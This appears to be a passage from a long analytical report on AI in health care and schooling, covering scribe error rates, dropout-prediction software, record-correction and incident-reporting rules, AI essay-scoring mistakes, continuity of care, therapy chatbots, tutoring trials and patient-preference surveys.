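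Earlier tests found similar kinds of error. In the summer of 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 AI drafts of their own clinical notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented material in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included material in 9.3%. About one draft in 19 had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data exactly as the software wrote them, though some of those presumably needed no correction.

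Ontario tested AI scribes on the same two simulated visits before it approved 20 of them for doctors to buy from April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed details about mental health in at least one of the visits. Accuracy made up 4% of a bidder's possible score and had no pass mark, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%. Doctors have fairly objected that the test ignored their own review of the drafts, but the province didn't require the software to make doctors confirm that they had done so.

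Interpreters are another source of error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on staged visits with 20 interpreting mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes, and the other carried 12. A patient who needs an interpreter may also find it harder to check the note afterwards.

All these studies examined drafts, so they can't show how many errors remain after doctors sign the notes. AI notes should be compared with doctors' own notes, which also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits.

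### Correct data about the wrong question

A record can also mislead when every entry is correct. For about a decade, Wisconsin used software to predict whether each student entering high school would graduate on time, based on data such as test scores, attendance, discipline, family income and race. The software labelled students green, yellow or red. In 2023 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student would not graduate on time were wrong. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* adds that false alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black students than for white students.

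Yet *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores sorted students by risk accurately. Both findings can be true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students will not graduate on time, and the software flags 200 students, including 50 of those 100. The software is wrong about the other 150 flagged students, or 75%, who will graduate on time. But a flagged student has a 25% chance of not graduating on time, compared with about 6% for the rest.

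The individual scores also added little. The Markup reported that the researchers found data about whole schools or districts predicted dropout about as reliably as data about each student, and that the scores had little or no effect on graduation. Because Wisconsin is so segregated, a red label may mostly reflect which school the student attends, which the teacher already knows. A student who learned about the system said in The Markup that the state should use such data to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas and stop labelling children.

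An adviser who met a flagged student could ask about things the software had no data on, such as a sick parent or a new job. But an adviser who has already seen the red label may expect less of the student. If a school uses such scores, it would be safer to use them to decide where to send extra staff.

### Keeping and correcting the record

Professional codes require clinicians to keep accurate records, and a doctor who signs a scribe's draft takes responsibility for its contents. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected and gaps filled. An organisation normally has a month to respond to a correction request. It must also report any correction to everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

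In the United States, the federal health privacy rules (HIPAA) let a patient ask for a change to her record. The provider has 60 days to act and can extend this once by 30 days. It can refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete, but the patient may then add a statement of disagreement. If it accepts the change, it must make reasonable efforts to tell anyone it knows may rely on the old version to her detriment. This duty to tell others matters most when software has already copied the error into a summary.

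Another federal law, FERPA, lets American parents ask a school to correct inaccurate or misleading records, and students take over this right when they turn 18 or start college. The right covers a grade that someone recorded incorrectly, but not a complaint that the work deserved a higher grade. A Wisconsin student with a red label would have had nothing to correct if his attendance and test scores were accurate.

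The EU AI Act's requirement for relevant, representative input data covers only data that the deployer controls, and it may not protect an individual patient. A clinic could feed the refill system pharmacy records from a typical group of patients and still lack one woman's kidney test. The Act leaves room for a regulator to argue that data without kidney tests isn't good enough for these drugs, and for the clinic to answer that it didn't control the result because the hospital held it.

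### Who has to report a mistake

A correction helps one patient. To protect others, somebody has to tell the maker or a regulator that the software went wrong.

American hospitals must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the maker within ten working days if a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death. They report serious injuries to the maker. Makers normally have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and they must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals may, but need not, report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The hospitals' reporting duty doesn't cover doctors' offices.

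The rules apply only to medical devices, and in the United States a scribe that only drafts notes generally isn't one. England is stricter. Its health service told hospitals and clinicians in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices in the lowest risk class, according to the Auditor General of Ontario.

England's *duty of candour* requires a provider to tell the patient when an unintended incident during care causes at least moderate harm. The provider must do this as soon as it reasonably can, explain what it knows, apologise, and follow up in writing. For NHS bodies, the duty also covers incidents that could still lead to such harm. Doctors and nurses also have a professional duty to be open when a mistake causes, or might cause, harm or distress. Both duties apply whether a person or a program made the mistake, so nobody has to decide first whether the software counts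 as a medical device.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and within 10 after a death. A deployer that identifies one must tell the maker immediately, which means within 24 hours under the European Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). AI in medical devices already falls under separate rules for reporting injuries, so Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the rules for high-risk systems have now been postponed to 2027 and 2028, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet.

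The broadest advice is voluntary guidance published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* asks hospitals to treat unsafe AI recommendations, biased outputs and sharp drops in performance after an update as patient safety events, even if nobody was harmed. It advises hospitals to log these events internally and, where appropriate, report them to an independent body without naming the hospital or the patient. Both organisations argue that voluntary reporting lets hospitals learn from one another without new regulation.

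This covers scribes and near misses, which the FDA's rules for hospitals mostly leave out. But a hospital can ignore it, and a report without names does not inform the patient. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification in responsible AI use, which is also voluntary. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that it assesses hospitals, not AI products.

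### Why nobody reports the missing sentence

Suppose the woman's kidneys get worse over the next six months. This can happen to anyone with high blood pressure, so her doctor may not recognise it as an injury, and no duty to report begins until someone does.

If he suspects the tablets, he will probably report a drug side effect. To connect it to the scribe, he would have to look beyond the refill to his own note and remember a remark she made six months ago. By then the clinic may have deleted the recording.

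If he does make the connection, he still has to fill in a form, which may have categories for falls, wrong drugs and faulty equipment but none for software that left a sentence out of a note before a doctor signed it. The obvious choice is "documentation error", which makes it the doctor's mistake, and the software's maker may never hear about it. The moral crumple zone then affects safety as well as blame, because the scribe can go on leaving out the same kind of remark in other clinics.

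Near misses go unrecorded even more easily. A doctor who spots an invented allergy quickly deletes it, which protects his patient but not the next doctor's. The deletion is useful evidence if the clinic keeps a record of it. At Davis, the software's vendor recorded how much of each draft doctors changed, and the median was 9% of the words. Many of those changes were probably stylistic, so a button for marking factual errors would give clearer information. The doctors' survey on errors took a median of 38 seconds per note, yet most doctors rated fewer than the 20 notes requested.

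### Wrong marks in Massachusetts and Texas

Schools rarely have anything like a hospital's incident reports. They mostly find wrong marks when somebody complains, and this worked in Massachusetts in 2025. In mid-July, a teacher in Lowell compared some of her students' state test essays with the scores AI had given them, and they didn't match. One essay had received zero points out of seven, and a district official who read it again gave it six.

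The teacher told her principal and the district, and the state's testing contractor investigated. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts. The contractor rescored them and checked random batches of others. Massachusetts had given districts preliminary results and a set period to question them, so the correction came before the scores were final.

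A small random check could easily have missed the fault. About one essay in 540 was affected, so a sample of 1,000 would have contained about two affected essays on average, with a 15% chance of containing none. The teacher was better placed to notice the fault than a random check because she knew what her students could do, and a zero looked wrong to her.

Texas relies on districts to request rescores, and in 2025 Dallas requested them for more than 5,400 answers. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, published by the teachers' association ATPE, reports that scores rose on 85% of the third-grade tests among them. That rate is high enough to justify a random check of third-grade essays, even though Dallas chose which answers to send.

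The answers also come late. The Longview News-Journal explains that the new scores arrive weeks after the school year ends, and that some students think they have failed in the meantime. Arlington, another Texas district, had 4,370 requests still uncounted when the state published its 2025 school ratings, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

Texas also found errors without waiting for complaints. In 2026, as part of an annual review, subject experts checked short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, in more than 1.6 million exams. The Texas Tribune reported that about 1.7% of the exams, roughly 27,000, gained points. According to Texas Public Radio, the state said its essay-scoring engine had marked none of those answers. The audit still caught errors that complaints would mostly have missed, since few families would have paid $50 to question a one-word answer.

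### Who could have noticed

The teacher in Lowell noticed the problem because she knew the students and could see both the essays and the marks, and she had somewhere to report it. Her case seems to support the view that a professional must deal with the student, but she hadn't marked the essays or approved the scores. A school could give every teacher the same opportunity to notice and report errors while software did the first marking.

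The doctor, who was in the room, has the best chance of noticing at the time that a scribe has left something out. A reviewer who sees only the note can't tell that a sentence is missing. But if the clinic keeps the recording for a while, with the patient's agreement, an auditor can compare a sample of notes with what people said. Fox and colleagues did this without any doctor from the original visit, though their results show that an auditor has to state the standard they used. Doctors can also audit their own notes, as *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* had them do, but a doctor who missed an error when signing may miss it again.

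Once somebody has found an error in one patient's note, a log of software versions and data sources can help the clinic find other patients with the same problem, which neither doctors nor patients can do on their own. The log won't show that the first note was wrong, because the software recorded its mistake as normal output.

Patients can check facts about their own lives. The woman would know that nobody examined her over the telephone, or that the transplant was her husband's. She might not recognise a wrong dose, and she is unlikely to notice that a remark about a blood test is missing unless the clinic asks her. "Is anything missing from this list of things we agreed to do?" is a better question than "Is this note correct?", and the clinic could use software to send it the same evening. Someone with the authority to change the record would then have to read her answer.

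Errors can be caught without a professional in every exchange, as long as the facts can be checked against another source, such as the doctor, the patient, the teacher or a recording. The refill system in Utah has few such sources, because the patient deals only with software and the reviewing doctor sees only what the software collected. A company that wants to run such a system without a doctor reviewing each case should check a sample of its renewals against patients' full medical records, and phone some patients a few weeks later to ask how they are.

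## Whether a relationship with a person changes health and learning

A clinic that phones its patients may catch errors in their records, but some people also think a relationship with a doctor or teacher is good in itself. Noddings holds that a student whom no adult at school knows is missing something, even if his marks are excellent. Trials can't settle whether this is true, because they measure things like marks and symptoms, and the claim is that other things matter too.

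Others say that a relationship with a clinician or teacher makes patients healthier or helps students learn. Trials can test that claim, and it may turn out to be true only for some people. Where software gets better results, anyone who values human contact for its own sake has to say how much health or learning they would give up for it.

### Seeing the same doctor for years

*Continuity of care* usually means seeing the same doctor over a long period. In 2018, Denis Pereira Gray and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of continuity and death rates. In 18 of them, patients with more continuity were less likely to die.

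In Norway, residents can register with a named family doctor, or GP. Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues (2021), in *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality*, used national records on 4,552,978 people. Patients who had been with their GP for two or three years had 8% lower odds of dying than those who had been with theirs for one year. After more than 15 years, the odds were 25% lower. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 patients with a one-year relationship died, about 7 or 8 in every 1,000 similar patients with a relationship of more than 15 years would.

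*Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, a later systematic review, concludes from moderate-certainty evidence that continuity probably reduces premature deaths by 10% to 15%. The estimate comes from four studies, and about four-fifths of their patients were in Sandvik's Norwegian study.

The association may be stronger in long-term illness. *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality* looked at Norwegians with COPD, a chronic lung disease. Those who saw their own GP for less than a quarter of their COPD consultations had a 47% higher risk of dying within two years than those who did so for at least three-quarters.

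None of these Norwegian studies assigned patients to doctors at random. People who become very ill need urgent appointments and often have to take whichever doctor is free, so poor health can be a cause of low continuity as well as a result of it. People who move house lose their GP and may differ in health from those who stay. *Continuity of care in general practice in Norway* notes that Norwegians can change GP twice a year, so patients' own preferences may affect who has a long relationship. A patient can also stay registered with one GP for years while seeing others. Researchers can adjust for age and known illnesses, but not for everything that makes people stay with a doctor.

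The result also depends on how researchers measure continuity. Geroldinger, Sauter and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality and continuity of care*, studied 51,717 Austrians who took diabetes drugs. Continuity with GPs was not associated with mortality. When the team counted visits to all kinds of doctor, patients with more continuity were more likely to die, perhaps because some of them missed out on specialist care. Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021), in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality*, argue that the usual measure may overestimate the benefits. They propose one based on the GP's whole list of patients, which should depend less on how ill any one patient is.

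A fairer comparison would use patients whose doctors retire, since retirement ends the relationship for reasons unrelated to the patient's health. But retirement also disrupts care in other ways, so even this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the relationship.

If continuity does save lives, the reason might be the relationship or just the doctor's knowledge of the patient. A GP who has spent 15 years treating the woman who takes blood-pressure tablets would probably remember her earlier kidney tests. He might also see that she looks unwell, or get her to admit that she skips doses. Software with a complete record could supply the test results, but it is harder to predict whether she would tell it about the skipped doses.

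### The bond between therapist and patient

Researchers have studied the relationship itself most closely in psychotherapy. The *therapeutic alliance* is the emotional bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) summarises findings that when a patient rates the alliance more highly, her symptoms tend to ease by the next session, even after researchers account for the possibility that earlier improvement raised the rating. The alliance and the symptoms seem to affect each other.

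This is better evidence than the continuity studies provide, because it follows changes in the same patient and establishes which came first, but it is still a correlation. A patient who finally makes a phone call she has dreaded for months may think better of her therapist that week and feel less anxious the next, and the phone call could explain both. Researchers can't randomly assign patients to a good bond, but they can randomly assign them to a person or to software and ask each group about the bond.

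### Therabot

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot. For four weeks, 106 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder used it on their phones, while 104 others with the same conditions waited for access. Users' symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average and their symptoms of anxiety by 31%. Worries about weight and body image fell by 19% in those with eating disorders. Users reported that they trusted the software about as much as patients trust a mental health professional, and communicated with it about as well.

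A waiting list is a weak comparison because participants knew whether they were getting help, and several hours with any attentive listener might have done some good. The trial also had no group with human therapists, so the claim about trust compares Therabot's users with patients in other studies.

Clinicians and researchers read every Therabot message after it went out. They stepped in 15 times because they were worried about a user's safety, for example after someone mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. This monitoring probably contributed little to most users' improvement, but it may have been the most important part of the service for someone with suicidal thoughts.

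Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. It found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety, but it was a small pilot and could have missed a modest benefit. The field is also young. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included only ten studies after an updated search in August 2026.

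### The same therapy with human, AI or no comments

Hlynsson's own trial comes closest to measuring what a person adds to therapy. The Swedish team gave three groups of adults with social anxiety the same nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question anxious thoughts and face situations they fear. One group received written comments on their exercises from a human therapist about once a week, another received comments drafted by a language model and checked by a psychologist, and the third received no comments. A fourth group waited for treatment. All the participants had agreed that the researchers might mislead them, and the team misinformed half of those who received comments about who had written the comments.

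Social anxiety fell from about 40 points on a 68-point scale to the 20s among participants who took the course, while the waiting group stayed at 40. Participants with AI comments finished 1.15 points worse than those with human comments, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 points in the AI's favour to 5.9 against it. Before the trial, the team had decided to call the AI no worse only if they could rule out a gap of more than 3.3 points in favour of human comments, so the result is inconclusive. They had planned for 480 participants and stopped at 263.

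The team also couldn't detect any benefit from comments. People who worked through the course alone scored about one point better than those who received comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only 20 of the 44 people who worked alone completed the final questionnaire, compared with 96 of the 176 who received comments, and those who didn't complete it may have done worse. By contrast, earlier research that Hlynsson and colleagues cite found that human guidance works slightly better than automated guidance and keeps more people in treatment. If comments made little difference in this trial whoever wrote them, the similar results for human and AI comments provide little evidence about whether AI can do a therapist's work.

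Participants' ratings of the alliance rose during treatment. The ratings did not differ detectably by who actually wrote the comments or by who participants were told had written them. However, the deception only partly worked. Participants who were told that a person had written the comments later rated the author at 46.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human).

The psychologist who checked the AI's comments changed none of them, so participants read exactly what unsupervised software would have sent. The trial is therefore a rough test of how software alone affects symptoms, but not of whether it is safe, since a reviewer may be needed only once in several thousand messages. The trial is also weak evidence about deep relationships, because ten of the 13 human therapists were students in their last term of clinical training, and they communicated with their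 patients in writing. Seeing the same therapist every week for a year could have effects that this trial could not detect.

### Teachers who know their students

The correlations in education are similar to those in health care. A 2011 meta-analysis by Debora Roorda and colleagues covered 61 studies of good teacher-student relationships and achievement, with 52,718 students. It found a small to medium association with achievement and a stronger one with engagement, meaning how much effort and interest students showed. This fits Noddings's claim that students are more willing to learn from a teacher they trust.

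The opposite explanation would also fit, because a teacher finds it easier to get on with a student who works hard and does well. Better evidence comes from pupils who happen to have the same teacher again in a later year. Using records from North Carolina, Andrew Hill and Daniel Jones found small but significant gains in test scores among such pupils in primary school. This offers some support for Noddings's proposal to keep classes and teachers together for about three years, although the gains could come as easily from the teacher knowing what each child finds difficult as from affection.

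### Three trials of AI in tutoring

Three well-known trials are often used to argue about whether students need human tutors. Each compared something different.

In the first, the software helped a human tutor. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied 783 tutors who taught maths by text chat for a company, and randomly gave about half of them a button that suggested ways to respond to a pupil's mistake. The tutors taught 1,013 pupils aged roughly 8 to 12 in the southern United States over seven weeks in spring 2024. Pupils passed the short test on the lesson in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and 62% when they didn't. Among the tutors with the lowest ratings, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it.

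The tool made no significant difference to year-end maths scores, which the researchers had originally planned to use as their main outcome. Most pupils had little exposure to it, partly because they kept switching between tutors with and without it. Pupils were also no more likely to say their tutor cared how well they did. Every pupil in the trial had a human tutor, so the trial shows that software can improve a person's teaching, but it did not test what happens without a human tutor.

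The second is the British maths trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints when they got a question wrong, and 74 to chat with a tutor. They also randomised whether the tutor wrote the messages in each chat or checked and approved messages from Google's LearnLM model.

Both kinds of chat worked much better than hints for fixing the immediate mistake. Pupils got the question right on the second try 93.0% of the time with LearnLM, 91.2% with a tutor alone and 65.4% with a hint. On the first question of the next topic, which tests whether the learning carries over, they were right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over tutors alone on that question is uncertain, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points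 worse to 12.4 points better.

Tutors adjusted the pace in 44.3% of the messages they edited, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. They changed the tone in another 19.5%. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no information about earlier sessions. These changes may well have kept some pupils from giving up, but the trial couldn't show how much the tutors' work improved learning because no group received LearnLM's messages unedited. The chat also looked the same to pupils whether a tutor or LearnLM had written the messages.

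In the third trial, students used the software on their own. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor built for a Harvard physics course in autumn 2023. Over two weeks, each of 194 students had one lesson at home with the AI tutor and another in class, where experienced instructors led group activities. Shimabukuro (2025) gives median test scores of 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, a difference of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations depending on the method, which is very large for an educational experiment.

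But the AI gave each student individual help at their own pace, while the instructors taught a whole class. A human tutor might have done as well or better one-on-one. The students had also chosen physics at a selective university and still had instructors for the rest of the course, so the result may not apply to a struggling 12-year-old who has nobody to ask. Results elsewhere are more modest, even for motivated adults. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies of surgical training with 268 participants and found a small advantage for AI tutoring, with low certainty.

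### The same software with and without a tutor

None of these three trials gave some students a system alone and others the same system with a human tutor, so they can't show what a person adds.

*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) studied 635 students at a middle school in the eastern United States. The students practised maths on IXL, a program that adapts to each student's answers but isn't a chatbot. In the autumn they used it without tutors. In the spring, university students tutored them by video twice a week. Tutors checked in on students in the lower-scoring half of each year group, giving each about seven and a half minutes a session. Students in the upper half had to ask for help, and one tutor covered about ten of them.

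Among the 287 students with scores near the middle, progress on a standardised test rose from about 1.3 times the national norm in the autumn to about 1.9 times in the spring. They also spent 25% more time on the program. In the full sample, the improvement in test progress was smaller, and chance could explain it. Nearly all of it came from the lower-scoring students, whom the tutors approached. The higher-scoring half, who could request human help, progressed no faster on the test than they had with the software alone.

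This suggests that struggling students gain more from a person than confident students do, and perhaps that tutors shouldn't wait to be asked, but the evidence isn't firm for either claim. The study compared the same students in autumn and spring, so anything else that changed between the two could have affected the result. The two groups differed in ability as well as in the kind of help they got, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of help near the line dividing the groups.

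The improvement may also have little to do with a relationship. Students may practise more because they know a tutor can drop in at any moment. An adult can usefully keep a class on task without knowing the students well.

A better trial would randomly assign students to one of three groups, all with the same current AI tutor. The first group would use it alone. In the second, a human tutor would approve the AI's messages without the students noticing. The third would also spend ten minutes a week with the same named person. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of human checking, and comparing the third with the second would measure the effect of knowing the person. The trial should last at least a school year, because seven weeks is hardly long enough for a relationship to form. The same design would work for patients with high blood pressure. No randomised trial of this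 kind with a current language model seems to exist yet.

### Where the saved time goes

Like Swanson, the physics researchers hoped AI would free time for better teaching. They wanted it to teach the basics at home and leave class time for group work and harder problems (Harvard, 2024). But software doesn't always save time, as the Michigan teaching assistants found.

When software does save time, that time may go to serving more people rather than spending longer with each one. The LearnLM trial didn't measure how long tutors spent on each pupil, but 14 of its 17 tutors said the model was most useful for letting them support several pupils at once.

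Therapists would face the same choice. Hlynsson and colleagues put the usual time for written feedback at about 20 minutes per patient a week, so a therapist with 30 patients spends ten hours a week on it. If software drafted the comments and she could check each patient's in five minutes, the work would take two and a half hours. She could spend the other seven and a half hours phoning each of her 30 patients for 15 minutes, or checking comments for another 90 patients whom she never speaks to. The second option might well do more good if the waiting list is long, but it would be misleading to say that it frees her to spend time with patients.

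Replacing some human contact with software doesn't always reduce learning much. Gurung and colleagues describe a year-long randomised trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which each tutor had four pupils and taught two at a time on alternating days, while the other two used software. The pupils' test scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with ordinary schooling. An earlier trial of daily tutoring with a person had found a gain of 0.26, and the alternating version cost about 30% less. Pupils in the alternating version still saw a tutor regularly, for half as many hours.

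Extra staff time produces continuity only if patients or students spend it with someone they already know. In both the LearnLM and Tutor CoPilot trials, pupils got whichever tutor was available. To provide continuity, a clinic could let software handle three of a patient's four 90-day refills each year and use the time saved for a longer appointment with the patient's own doctor at the fourth.

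## What patients say they want and what they choose

A patient might dislike the idea of software handling three of her four refills each year, even if it left her doctor more time for the fourth. The clinic could ask her which arrangement she prefers, or it could offer her both and see which she picks. People's *stated preference* is what they say they want in a survey, and their *revealed preference* is what they choose, or rate highly once they have tried it.

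Patients' survey answers and their choices can both mislead. A survey answer has no consequences for the patient, who may also be imagining a different product from the one the clinic uses. A choice is better evidence, but only if the patient had an alternative. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight, when no doctor is available, hasn't chosen it over a doctor.

### "With a doctor" and "instead of a doctor"

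*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of patients, collected answers from 13,806 people at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. One question was who should make a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors. Of those who answered, 72.9% wanted AI and doctors to work together, with doctors making the final decision. Another 13.6% wanted both to have equal authority, 6.6% wanted doctors alone, 4.4% wanted AI alone, and 2.5% wanted both, with the AI making the final decision.

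Of these patients, 93% want AI involved in diagnosis, and 93% don't want it to have the final say. A software company and a doctors' union could each accurately report only the figure that suits them.

Yet in the same questionnaire, 42.9% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. That question didn't mention a doctor. Many people who would accept a decision from software evidently still prefer a doctor's when they have the choice.

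The hospitals surveyed whoever was willing, mostly in radiology departments, so the percentages aren't representative of any country's patients. They also reflect opinion in 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long.

Sponsors and headline writers can use wording in a similar way. In 2024, a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre found that 52% of 1,006 Americans were open to AI as part of their care. Healio's *Despite being ‘scary,’ 70% of US patients comfortable with AI use* (2024) took its headline figure from the same poll, but the 70% were comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment, which is a much narrower claim (Ohio State Wexner Medical Center, 2024). The medical centre was itself piloting Microsoft's note-taking software at the time. A sponsor that wants to introduce such software has a reason to ask about it, though that doesn't make the answer false.

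### Less open to AI, but still asking it questions

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) repeated its poll on 16–20 January 2026 and found that 42% of 1,007 adults were open to AI as part of their care, down ten points from the earlier poll. The margin of error was 3.5 points, so the drop is probably too large to be chance. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%. Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the drop in openness to the usual cycle of hype and expects it to reverse as people learn what AI is good for. His explanation is a guess, and people may instead have learned something that put them off.

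"Part of their care" could mean a scribe, a triage chatbot or a diagnosis, so a clinic can't tell from the poll which of these uses patients object to.

According to the same release, 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. This is hard to reconcile with a poll by the health research organisation KFF, which found in late February that only about 3 in 10 adults had sought health information from AI tools in the past year, compared with about 8 in 10 who had asked a professional (The Star, *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice*, 2026). The 51% probably refers only to people who already use AI, since AuntMinnie's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* gives the Ohio State poll's figures for other uses, such as understanding symptoms, for that group only.

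*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports on an October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults. At least sometimes, 85% got health information from health care providers and 22% got it from AI chatbots. Healthcare Dive reported that 65% of those who got information from providers called it extremely or very accurate, but only 18% of chatbot users said the same of information from chatbots. Nearly half of the chatbot users called chatbots very convenient.

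*Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*, from the market-research firm EMARKETER, uses the same survey and stresses that 59% never use them. A firm selling chatbots could have used the 22% to write the opposite headline.

The share of people who use AI for health also depends on the time frame. A Gallup poll described by PhillyVoice found that 25% had done so in the past 30 days. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 *ever* used chatbots for any of eight health reasons. The rise from 22% to 34% isn't a trend, because the question that produced the 34% figure was easier to answer yes to.

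### A clinician in the room or a more accurate machine

Asking people to choose between imperfect options reveals more than asking whether they like AI. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) gave 3,000 American adults such choices in December 2024. Each respondent imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a clinic, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI would give a first diagnosis. Respondents then picked one visit from each of six pairs. The visits all cost the same but differed at random in six features, including how accurate the AI was and whether a clinician was present.

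This method, a *conjoint experiment*, estimates how much each feature adds to the chance that someone picks a visit, averaged over all the other features.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Added chance of being picked (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
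| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data representative of Americans | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the FDA | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

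A clinician's presence mattered more than any single form of official approval. The estimate implies that people chose a visit with a clinician over one without about 68% of the time, and that something else outweighed the clinician's presence in the remaining choices.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that accuracy mattered most. This holds across the range they tested, but it depends on including an AI worse than a general practitioner, which no clinic should offer. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, while having a clinician there adds 18.4. On these figures, a clinic that has such an AI and can afford only one improvement would please more patients by providing the clinician.

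The features ranked differently in another experiment. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) found that learning a regulator had approved an AI device raised people's odds of intending to use it by 73%, while high rather than low performance raised them by 59% and oversight by a health professional by 47%. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that any of the three could be the most important. The safest reading of both studies is that people want all these features and will trade one for another.

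The University of Michigan's own press article, Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, adds "Patients say not without a doctor nearby" to its headline. This makes a clinician's presence sound like a requirement rather than part of a trade-off, though the text explains that performance mattered more.

It is also unclear from the Michigan experiment what respondents expected the clinician to do. "Present during the visit" could mean that she checked the diagnosis, talked to the patient, or stood by in case something went wrong. Respondents who hoped she would catch the AI's mistakes may have been too optimistic, since the doctors in Biro's simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If respondents wanted somebody to talk to, a clinician who approves the diagnosis from another building would not satisfy them. Every visit involved AI, so respondents could not choose a doctor working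 alone.

### The same words under another name

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2023 study in which 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system were shown replies to three invented messages. One asked for a routine refill, one asked about a side effect, and one was about a possible cancer on a scan. Each reply was written by either doctors or GPT-3.5, an early language model. Respondents were told that a human wrote it, that a computer did, or nothing about the author, and the label was sometimes false.

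On a five-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for respondents felt. They were also longer and more detailed, which may fully explain the higher scores. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024) also found higher satisfaction with AI replies, and suggests that clinicians' replies are rated lower because they are extremely short. Doctors with more time might close the gap by adding two sentences to their replies.

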